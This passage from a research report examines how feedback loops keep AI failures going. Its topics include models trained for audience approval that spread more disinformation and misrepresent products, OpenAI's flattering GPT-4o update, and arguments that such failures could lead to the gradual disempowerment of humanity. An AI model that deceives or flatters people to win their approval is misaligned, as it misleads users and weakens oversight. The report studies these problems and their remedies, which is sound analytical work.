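| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

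Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose the most, nearly tripling while its posts' win rate against the original model went from 50% to about 57.5%. In one post about a bombing, the trained model gave the death toll as 80 instead of at least 78.

The evidence on sales is much weaker. El and Zou ran each check three times. Llama's pitches misrepresented the product in 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of cases before training, and in 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% after it. Most of the increase therefore comes from the low 1.76% reading. On social media, Llama won more contests while spreading less disinformation, so a model doesn't have to deceive people to win them over.

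El and Zou also asked real people to compare product descriptions written by Llama before and after training. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This was close to the simulated result, so the simulated customers were a fair guide to which descriptions people liked. But the participants only read the descriptions, whereas someone who buys a phone case described as silicone and receives a hard plastic one can return it and leave a bad review.

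The results also depended on how the audience was simulated. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar traits instead of with biographies, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose on average, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The experiment is good evidence that selecting messages for popularity can make a model less truthful, but it leaves out the reputations, laws and repeat customers that restrain sellers in real markets.

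Competition can also push companies to correct a fault. Google began verifying all its advertisers in 2020 and had verified more than 90% of them by 2025. Meta's staff noted that this was leading regulators and the industry to expect more of other companies.

### Ordinary mismanagement and automation

Much of this looks like ordinary mismanagement. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI systems fail for many of the same organisational reasons as power stations and aircraft, and that developers are wrong to treat their technology as wholly new. The cases largely support them. Challenger and Silicon Valley Bank failed without AI, and Robodebt's main calculation was a division. Automation has more effect on how far a failure spreads before someone stops it than on whether it happens.

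Robodebt raised unlawful debts against an average of about 1,800 people a week. If each person's case had taken a caseworker half a day to investigate, the work would have required about 180 full-time caseworkers. The cost of labour limits how many mistakes an organisation can make, and automation removes much of that limit.

Speed creates a similar problem when people have to check what a machine has already done. Meta left suspicious adverts from some Chinese agencies running until a person reviewed them, and staff noted that the delay gave scammers time to reach a huge audience. Horwitz, the Reuters reporter, placed test adverts asking whether people wanted a 10% return every week. The adverts began running within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 users. Meta's software also offered to improve them with AI-written text that promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system".

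Automated decisions are also more uniform. If 100 caseworkers each judge people's income in their own way, some will ask for payslips and reach different answers from their colleagues, which may reveal a fault. A single rule applied to every case produces no such disagreements. But uniformity can make repair easier. Once the Australian government gave up income averaging, it could cancel all the debts that depended on it with one decision.

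Finally, a calculation can seem more objective than it is. Robodebt calculated debts from official tax records, and the annual totals in those records could be correct even when the debts were wrong. Kroll and colleagues describe an American healthcare model that used patients' past costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Because of unequal access to care, Black patients had lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that this proxy would introduce it.

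People near the system may take the blame for its mistakes. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although people are generally poor at supervising a machine that does most of the work. A company that can blame such a failure on one inattentive employee has less reason to redesign the system.

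## Are persistent failures harder to correct than isolated errors?

Robodebt lasted for years, whereas OpenAI withdrew its most flattering model within days. Such cases differ in too many ways to settle whether feedback makes a failure harder to correct. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, give a reason to expect that it does. They argue that the most neglected failures of deployed AI "degrade correction", meaning that they weaken the people and institutions that would have caught them. Theirs is a perspective article without new data, so the idea still needs testing. A full version of the argument has four premises:

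1. Correcting an output or a model leaves the source of the failure in place, so the failure returns.
2. The feedback loop spoils the evidence. Measured accuracy stays high, and no untouched group remains for comparison.
3. People and institutions come to depend on the system and lose the skill or the staff to do without it.
4. The way back differs from the way in, so removing the original cause does not end the failure.

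### Repairs that miss the source

A repair can miss the source of an error, as when engineers reset a model but left its logs biased and the error came back. Errors can also return through an AI agent's memory. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that an agent may store something from a passing exchange and later treat it as established knowledge. Suppose a purchasing agent wrongly notes that a supplier delivers for free. The company replaces the agent's model with a better one, but the new model reads the old note and makes the same mistake.

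Suppose a company's AI agent repeats a purchasing mistake because of a false claim in a note it keeps. If deleting the note would end the mistake, this is a repeated error whose source the company overlooked. It becomes a stabilised failure if the agent copies the claim into its purchase reports and later uses those reports to update its notes. If someone then deletes only the note, the agent will restore the claim from the reports.

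Failures without feedback can also return. If engineers restored the hidden videos from 29 February by hand without fixing the date bug, it would hide more of them in the next leap year. Feedback can leave copies of an error in more places, but it can also remove an error that nobody has repaired. For example, retraining on accurate logs gradually corrected the overrated video's rating.

### Accuracy that rises as more tumours go unseen

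*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where radiologists confirm an AI system's suggestions and the system learns from their confirmations. The radiologists get less practice working without the AI, so they catch fewer of the tumours it misses.

Suppose 100 patients have tumours and the AI flags 90 of them. At first, radiologists find eight of the ten it misses, so the hospital knows of 98 tumours, of which the AI flagged 92%. A few years later, radiologists find only two of the ten it misses, so the hospital knows of 92 tumours, of which the AI flagged 98%. The AI's measured detection rate has risen by six points although its true rate is still 90%, and the number of patients with an undetected tumour has risen from two to eight.

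Many of these patients will eventually develop symptoms, so a hospital that links its scans to later diagnoses can discover the problem, perhaps years late. Comparisons also rarely disappear altogether, because some hospitals will not have bought the system and records from before its launch will still exist. Researchers can sometimes find an independent measure, such as the health survey that Lum and Isaac used in Oakland. But the choice of comparison can change the answer, as it did in the best-known study of whether doctors lose skill by working with AI.

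### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on or off according to the date, so their doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the software arrived.

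The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found adenomas in 145 of 648 unaided examinations, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

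The detection rate was 25.3% on days when the software was on, which is 2.9 percentage points higher than the unaided rate in the same months but 3.1 points lower than the rate before the software arrived. A hospital that compared only days with and without the software in those months would conclude that it helped. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because working with it had already made the doctors in the control group worse.

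The 25.3% is also a reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. If adenomas had become rarer among the patients, or the doctors had become busier, detection would have fallen on both kinds of day. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued that this workload might explain the fall. He also questioned whether doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits.

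*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the study a "contested first signal" and lists further objections. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination did not fall. The two groups of patients also differed, but differences in age and sex are a weaker objection because adjusting for them barely changed the result. The adjustment could not account for workload, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

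In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed "skill reallocation" as another explanation. Doctors may practise less at what the software does well and give more attention to other parts of the examination. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the software is absent or wrong. In a published reply, the Polish team described its own study as hypothesis-generating.

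### What happened when doctors gave the software up

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors after they stopped using the software. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. Its rates are for examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

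| Doctors | Before the software | While using it | After giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with over 1,000 past colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The final rate did not differ significantly from the first in either group, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the experience that whole group was gaining during the trial could hide some loss of skill.

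Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, so any loss of skill might be temporary. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a Japanese centre that put the software in half of its examination rooms for three years. Its doctors also worked both with and without the software, yet their unaided detection did not decline, which complicates this explanation. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, found this reassuring but noted that some of the research team had developed the software.

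Colonoscopy therefore offers little evidence of a lasting loss of skill, but experiments on other tasks have found that people do worse just after losing access to AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading questions, about half of them with AI help at first. On the last three questions, which everyone answered alone, the group that had used AI got 76% right and the other group 89%. The AI group also skipped more questions, so part of the gap may come from lower motivation. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review of several similar results, in which people did better with generative AI but no better, and sometimes worse, once they lost it. These results don't show how long the disadvantage lasts.

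An organisation can also come to depend on a system even when its staff are as skilled as ever. Professionals interviewed for *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) said they had become less sharp at planning and checking work by hand, but one of them also doubted that anyone could sell an alternative "when we're 15% faster". An office that has cut its reviewers from 20 to five because of such gains can't switch the system off next week, however good the remaining five are.

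An organisation can often correct a fault without withdrawing the system, even when people depend on it. If detection software misses one type of polyp, its maker can improve it while hospitals continue to depend on it. Dependence is a greater obstacle when withdrawing the system is the only way to remove the fault, or when people have lost the skill they need to notice it.

### A tipping point in human checking

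Suppose an office uses software to decide insurance claims, and *x* is the share of claims it decides without a human check. When staff check most claims, they regularly find mistakes, so managers see that checking is worthwhile. When staff check few claims, they find few mistakes, and managers move them to other work. As a result, *x* drifts towards 0 if it is below a tipping point of 0.4 and towards 1 if it is above. A simple rule with this behaviour gives the change in *x* each month as

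*Δx = x(1 − x)(x − 0.4)*

*x* does not change at 0, 0.4 or 1, but only 0 and 1 are stable, because after any small disturbance *x* moves away from 0.4.

Suppose *x* is 0.3 when several reviewers fall ill, and their colleagues skip enough checks to raise it to 0.5. Without the staff shortage, *x* would have fallen to about 0.13 in six months. Instead, it keeps rising after everyone returns to work, because it is now above the tipping point.

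| Months after the shortage | Share decided without a check | Cut needed to reach the tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

If a manager orders checks on an extra 15% of claims as soon as the reviewers return, *x* drops to 0.35 and then keeps falling without further effort. If the manager gives the same order six months later, *x* drops only to 0.61 and then starts to rise again. This is hysteresis, because the office's old habits did not return when its staffing did.

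The result depends on the office having two stable states. Hardt's basic model of retraining has only one, so its errors fade once engineers repair the logs. There is little evidence about which description fits real deployments better. Trivedi and colleagues argue that AI could tip a society into a bad arrangement from which escape "may be costly or impossible", but they rely on general theories of thresholds and lock-in. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models irreversible dependence on AI and uses the Polish colonoscopy results to help set the rate at which people forget skills. Those results show at most how quickly the doctors lost skill. To learn whether the loss is irreversible, researchers have to watch people return to working unaided, as Pedersen and colleagues did.

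The experiment on X's feed may be the closest thing to evidence of hysteresis, but it did not follow anyone who turned the algorithm on and then off again.

### Objections to the claim

The claim that persistent failures are harder to correct is empty if "persistent" means "resistant to correction". A theorem in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (Basir, 2026) illustrates how a definition can take the place of evidence. It states that if a system can reach an unacceptable state, oversight that acts only after the event cannot guarantee that the system never will. This nearly restates the meaning of "can reach", and it doesn't show how often oversight fails. The definition of a stabilised failure avoids this problem because it doesn't include how hard the failure is to correct.

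Another objection is that some isolated errors can never be undone. One wrong dose of a drug can kill. Kasneci and Kasneci note that when AI agents can use tools, a small mistake may alter data or trigger an irreversible process. But a government can refund people who paid false debts created by a persistent failure. If correcting a failure means undoing its harm, feedback makes no general difference to how hard a failure is to correct.

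If correcting a failure means preventing its next occurrence, it is fairer to compare a persistent failure with a repeated error of the same size, such as one caused by a bug, than with an isolated error. Persistent failures and repeated errors both continue until someone intervenes, while an isolated error may never happen again even if nobody does anything.

Persistent failures also give people more to study. A fault in 1% of 100,000 monthly decisions produces 1,000 examples a month. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls loss of skill the most visible of the harms it considers, because it appears in performance assessments, and in principle the simplest to remedy, by restoring the practice that AI displaced. However, someone has to assess doctors without the software to detect the loss. The Polish centres had those figures because a trial switched the software off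 on certain days, and a hospital that used it for every patient would have none. Similarly, the radiologists' six additional missed tumours would not appear in the hospital's records until the patients became ill.

A single well-placed change can end a loop. In the claims office, a heavy enough penalty for unchecked mistakes could move the tipping point above 1. The share of unchecked claims would then fall even from 0.99, slowly at first, without anyone having to push it below 0.4. Getting someone to make the change may be the hard part, as it was with Meta's scam adverts.

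### The claim that survives

A failure stabilised by a feedback loop is harder to correct than a repeated error of the same size if people repair only the output or the current model, and then judge the repair using data the system has influenced. The repair may not last, and the data may not show that it has failed. If there is a tipping point, delay makes correction even harder. But once people understand the loop and have the means to change it, a stabilised failure may be no harder to correct than a bug.

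The calculations and simulations show that this can happen. To find out how often it does, researchers could compare how long organisations take to correct failures with and without feedback, matching the failures for size and how easily people can notice them.

### Tests for a stabilised failure

An engineer can test whether a failure is stabilised by resetting the system or removing the original cause and watching what happens. Three of the examples respond differently to these tests.

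| Failure | After a reset alone | After removing the original cause alone |
|---|---|---|
| Date bug that hides videos | Returns when the bug next runs | Ends, once the site restores the videos |
| Prediction inflated by biased logs | Returns over several rounds | Fades over several rounds |
| Unchecked claims above the tipping point | Stays corrected if the share starts below 0.4 | Persists |

If a failure returns after a reset, the reset did not remove its source, which could be an ordinary bug. A gradual return is better evidence of feedback, especially if the failure grows faster when engineers give the system's own outputs more weight in training. The test also requires a reset to a version without the failure. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o was a poor test because the earlier version also flattered users.

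If a failure continues after an engineer removes its suspected cause, that is stronger evidence of a feedback loop, but the engineer may have removed the wrong cause or stopped watching too soon. In Hardt's model, strong feedback can make an error fade so slowly that it seems permanent, so it is important to check whether the failure is shrinking, holding steady or growing.

The most direct test is to break the suspected loop for some people and not for others. In the claims office, outside reviewers could audit a random sample of claims from every team and show the mistakes to a randomly chosen half of the teams. If those teams then checked more claims and the others did not, they had been checking few claims partly because they rarely saw mistakes.

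For colonoscopy, Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in a random order. If unaided detection fell during the periods with AI and recovered afterwards, the doctors' dependence would be temporary. If it stayed low after a sufficiently long period without AI, that would be evidence of hysteresis.

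## Ways to weaken a feedback loop, and how well they work

A company can weaken a feedback loop by changing what data it collects, how it measures success or how it decides what to launch, and a government can require it to act. This report has already covered some remedies for the data, such as Hardt's penalty on large predictions and the filter on discovered crimes. Neither works if the system has stopped collecting records on some of the people or places it makes decisions about.

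### Trying what the model rejected

Random exploration means occasionally overriding the model's choice at random to see what happens. The lender refused every member of one group because its model predicted a 14% default rate, when the true rate was 8%. If it lent to 100 of them chosen at random, about eight would default. If the 14% prediction were right, the chance of eight or fewer defaults would be only about 5%, so the lender would have good reason to lower its estimate. Its risk managers would have to accept about eight bad loans, which would leave those borrowers with debts they couldn't repay.

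On a video site, exploration has little effect on each viewer. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a Chinese short-video platform that shows a typical user about 400 videos a day. She watches 120 of them for at least five seconds. Suppose the platform gave 1% of those 400 places to videos picked at random, and she watched only one in ten of the random videos. She would then watch about 0.8 fewer videos a day. With over 400 million daily users, the platform would gain 1.6 billion random showings a day. But it has billions of videos, so the average video would get less than one random showing a day. The platform would learn faster by exploring whole categories, such as beekeeping.

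In spring 2022 the platform ran a campaign that accidentally tested exploration. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking score of these videos for a randomly chosen 10% of users, and ended the boost for each user once they had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who had no boost. About 18% of the users with the boost received a video, compared with 2% of the others.

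The reminders were meant to reduce late-night use, but it rose by 14.75% during the campaign week. Total use rose by 2.18% and stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect their interest in them. Their responses to the reminders revealed this interest, and the recommender then offered them more celebrity videos.

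If that is right, exploration corrected an error much like the low score of the beekeeping videos. But the recommender used the better data to hold people's attention, the opposite of the campaign's aim. Better data can therefore make things worse if the metric is wrong. The random assignment is good evidence that the boost increased use. The explanation is less certain, because the experiment had no group whose responses the recommender ignored.

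### Reweighting the records that exist

If a company has records on every group but more on some than others, it can give more weight to the people it rarely observes, just as a police department can with discovered crimes. Suppose a video site has 1,000 regular users and 1,000 new ones, and wants to know how many would like beekeeping videos. It gives each regular user an 80% chance of seeing one and each new user a 20% chance. Suppose also that 30% of the regular users and 60% of the new ones would actually like them.

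| Users | Chance of seeing the video | Saw it | Liked it | Weight | Weighted likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 regular | 80% | 800 | 240 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 300 |
| 1,000 new | 20% | 200 | 120 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 600 |

Of the 1,000 people who saw the video, 360 liked it, so the raw estimate is 36%. The weighted total is 900 likes among 2,000 users, which gives the right answer of 45%. In general, the estimate for *N* people is

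*(1/N) Σ y<sub>i</sub> / p<sub>i</sub>*

where the sum runs over the people the site observed, *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if person *i* liked the video and 0 otherwise, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of observing that person.

Reweighting takes little effort and doesn't affect anyone's service, so engineers can usually adopt it without asking anyone else. But it makes the estimate noisier. By a standard formula, these 1,000 weighted records give about as precise an estimate as 640 unweighted ones. If the site had shown the video to only 1% of new users, it would have ten records with a weight of 100 each, and one more or one fewer like among them would move the estimate by five percentage points.

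The site also has to log the probabilities when it makes each recommendation. Within each group, the chance of seeing the video must not depend on whether the person would like it. If the new users who saw it were mostly people who had searched for bees, the weighted estimate would be too high.

### Asking people at random

Another option is to find records that the system did not influence, such as the health survey that Lum and Isaac used in Oakland. Platforms can collect partly independent data by asking randomly chosen users about particular items, for example whether a post was worth their time. The platform chooses whom to ask, so the results depend less on which users like to click and rate things. Five of seven platforms at a workshop said they used such surveys, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024).

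Few people answer surveys, so platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in answers. Surveys measure satisfaction better than clicks do, but they cover only items that the recommender showed and users who haven't left, so their results still depend on the system.

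### Waiting for the long-run effect

Some faults please users at first and put them off later, so a longer test can reveal them. Google found that a short A/B test may suggest that more adverts bring in more money, but people who keep seeing poor adverts can learn to ignore them, an effect known as ads blindness. Suppose a site shows 25% more adverts and its revenue at first rises by 25%. If users then become 25% less likely to click on each advert, revenue ends up about 6% below its original level (1.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.94).

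*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes experiments that separated this learning from the immediate effect of a change. One group of users saw the changed adverts, usually for about three months, while a control group saw the normal ones. Then both groups saw the same adverts, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had seen before.

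To track the learning over time, the team also picked new users from the control population each day and showed them the changed adverts for that day only. They saw the same adverts as the long-exposed group, so a difference in clicks between the two groups showed how much the long-exposed users had learned. Researchers could use the same design to test whether the effects of a feed like X's last after people switch it off.

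The team's paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that learning depended on the quality of the adverts people had previously seen or clicked. Google changed its advert auction in 2011 to take long-term effects into account. It later cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the team says was good for both users and the business. This is Google's own account, but the company had a financial reason not to cut adverts unless it believed the result.

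A 2025 study of the music service Pandora also found that the effects of adverts take a long time to develop. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this study the effects of changing the number of adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. The paper is based on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

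They also describe two cases in which a short test would have favoured the worse content because the effect later reversed. Facebook removed some quality controls, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a randomly chosen group. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of users kept away from the change.

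The effects of most product changes don't reverse over time. In 95% of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months. Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The experts at the workshop thought that published research exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals make more interesting papers.

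But two months is too short to detect an effect like the one at Facebook, and the experts named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions. Sigerson and colleagues also acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies tend to end tests early when results are very good or very bad, so long-running tests are not typical. It makes sense to save long tests for changes that could lower quality, since few companies could run thousands of them.

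A longer test also helps only if the harm eventually affects the measure. Simionato, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, warn that a change can look neutral in the long run while driving users away. The flattering chatbot whose critics had left has this problem. A company can reduce it by counting everyone it assigned to each version, including those who leave.

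Google's finding may not apply to other companies. Facebook kept adverts out of the newsfeeds of a random group of users for nine years. In a sample of 53,083 people, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues found no significant difference in how much those with and without adverts valued Facebook (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2025). If adverts barely change what Facebook is worth to its users, a long-run test gives the company little reason to show fewer of them.

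### Separating launches from growth targets

Better measurements won't help if managers can ignore them. After withdrawing its flattering update, OpenAI said that faults in behaviour could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. Such a rule is easy to write, but it works only if managers with growth targets accept the delays. The power to block a launch is therefore safer with someone who is not responsible for those targets.

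Kroll and colleagues recommend senior roles dedicated to safety, and incentives for "curmudgeons", staff who habitually look for what could go wrong. They base this on past disasters in several industries, which are reasonable evidence that weak safety roles are dangerous, but weaker evidence that a new role would fix a particular AI company.

A launch rule can also fail if it compares each new version only with the current one. Suppose a company blocks any version that flatters users at least one percentage point more often than the current version does. Ten versions in a row could each add 0.9 points and pass, raising the rate by nine points in total. The company could prevent this by setting a fixed limit on the rate.

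A holdout that received none of the ten versions would also reveal the increase. According to Cunningham and colleagues, some platforms already set team goals based on comparisons with a holdout over six to twelve months. These goals can include quality as well as use. They would give a team a reason to care about the combined damage from its launches, even if each launch looked harmless.

### Pooling reports from the people affected

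Complaints can reveal faults that a company's own metrics miss, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. But Dai, Raji and colleagues argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026) that people noticed the flattery partly because it was easy to show in a funny or alarming post. Complaints about a fault that affects few people, or that looks dull in a screenshot, might never spread.

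One proposal is a permanent system in which people report problems with a particular AI product and an administrator looks for patterns. If the reports meet a set condition, the administrator has to act. The developer could run the system, which would let it correct faults quickly but also ignore them. A customer, such as a hospital, could use the reports to press its supplier for changes. An outside organisation would be more independent, but would know less about the product and have to rely on publicity or legal pressure.

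The main precedent is the US system for reporting vaccine side effects. Its staff look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Later analysis of its reports helped show that a heart inflammation linked to Covid vaccines mainly affected younger men. The US consumer finance regulator, in contrast, passes each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in those complaints. The tribunals that cancelled Robodebt debts one at a time had the same limitation.

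Reports are hard to interpret because not everyone is equally likely to send one. Suppose 100 of a bank's 10,000 applicants from one group report unfair treatment, and 60 of its 2,000 applicants from another group do. The rates are 1% and 3%. The bank could be treating the smaller group worse, or it could be treating both groups equally while members of the smaller group are three times as likely to complain.

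Dai and colleagues acknowledge this problem and several others. People may send false reports to manipulate the result, or may not know that they can report. Developers don't have to act on what the reports show, and independent projects often run out of money. The non-profit Mozilla collected reports from YouTube users through a browser extension and found that a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching had been recommended to them. YouTube responded in public but never said whether it had changed anything. Dai and colleagues know of no public system like the one they propose in mainstream use for AI, so its effect on feedback loops is untested.

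### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment and some kinds of policing, but not most video recommenders and chatbots. The article also doesn't specify whether a model "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it every few months, although retraining could produce the same loop.

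These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. There is therefore no record of enforcement to judge them by.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks their services pose to society at least once a year, including risks from their recommenders. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, pay for independent audits, and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

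The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of adverts and barriers to researchers who wanted data. Outsiders need data to detect a feedback loop, but the fine was not for the effects of X's recommender. A case against TikTok deals more directly with recommendations. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing its personalised recommendations, endless scrolling and autoplay. The finding is not final, and it doesn't establish that changing the design would weaken the loop.

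Regulators also depend on companies for much of their evidence. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued that a subsystem on its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked on a military tanker. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing had not explained to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. A platform could similarly fill its yearly assessment with tests that its recommender was sure to pass. The duty to allow audits and outside research makes that kind of selection harder.

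### When the remedy does harm

When a company adopts a new measure to correct an old target, that measure can become a target too. Sigerson and colleagues discuss a platform where people who are active after seven days are more likely to be active after 60. A team could raise the seven-day figure by sending a notification every seven days, but the people who came back because of it might be no more likely to stay. The company has to keep running some long experiments to find out whether a short-term measure still predicts the long-term outcome.

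Those experiments can give some people a worse service. Facebook's test left a group of users with weaker protection against clickbait for two years. A company could spread the burden by replacing the people in the holdout every three months, but then nobody would stay in it long enough for the company to measure a two-year effect.

Even finding out whether a loop exists can require deliberately bad predictions. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that replaces some of a model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern and regularly reverses that pattern. If certain kinds of case become more common whenever they receive a certain prediction, the predictions are probably changing the data. The test often detected loops in simulated data, but in some settings it also raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, although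 its threshold was set at 1%. It was also less likely to detect a loop when a smaller share of cases received arbitrary predictions. Making a few bad predictions on purpose could be acceptable in a spam filter but not in a hospital.

In medicine, patients can die because of exploration. Suppose the doctors at the hospital where 40% of severe cases survived with treatment and 10% without it didn't know these rates, and treated a random 50 of 100 severe cases. About 25 of the 100 would survive, compared with about 40 if the doctors treated everyone and 10 if they treated nobody. Randomisation is defensible when doctors don't know which choice is better, and medical trials have rules on consent and on stopping early once the answer is clear.

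Exploration is harder to justify in policing because residents can't opt out of it. If a department sends patrols to randomly chosen streets to improve its data, officers may stop or search people there who would otherwise have been left alone, and other streets lose patrols they may have needed. Surveys of residents about crimes they have suffered are slower and cost money, but they can fill some of the same gaps in the data without sending officers.

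## Could persistent failures add up to a catastrophe?

The failures described so far did serious harm, but people could still end them. The Australian government cancelled the Robodebt debts, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Some researchers argue that failures like these could eventually combine into an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three such outcomes: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. Permanent disempowerment could leave people alive and even prosperous, but with no real influence over the future and no realistic way to regain it.

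The argument that feedback could lead there has two main sources. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a society that loses control of its future by pursuing whatever it can measure. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them, and that AI could end that dependence. Neither source sets out its case in exactly this form, but together they give four premises:

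1. Proxy metrics drift away from what people want.
2. Institutions adapt to the proxies and come to need people less.
3. Correction weakens as dependence on AI grows.
4. Failures in different sectors support each other until nobody can reverse them.

### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between what society can measure and what it wants, because it can search through far more strategies than people can. For example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try hundreds of messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick measurement shows whether he has decided well. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live good lives.

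The cases support this premise for single products. YouTube's clicks and ChatGPT's approval ratings both became poor measures of what the companies said they wanted, as Goodhart's law would suggest. But YouTube replaced clicks with watch time and later added surveys, and OpenAI changed how it trained and tested its models.

Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. He predicts that improving the proxies will eventually become too complicated for people, who will hand the job to automated systems that also pursue something easy to measure. None of the cases has reached that stage. Meta's staff understood quite well how scam adverts got through, but the cost of removing the adverts held the staff back.

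### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep institutions serving their interests. One is explicit, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other is implicit, and comes from institutions needing human work to function. For example, a government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, whatever its politicians think of them. If most of its revenue came from automated companies, that reason would weaken.

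The paper applies the same reasoning to culture. Customs that left people unable to work could spread only so far, because societies needed the work. If AI did the work, that limit would disappear. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, criticises much of the paper's argument but considers this a great point.

In the Robodebt and Meta cases, institutions adapted to a number. The Australian government included its expected recoveries in its budget, and Meta capped how much revenue its fraud team could cost it. El and Zou's simulated contests for customers and voters provide similar evidence. But Meta still needed users, and the Australian government still needed votes. The argument for catastrophe requires institutions to keep operating after they stop needing people, and there is no case of that with AI.

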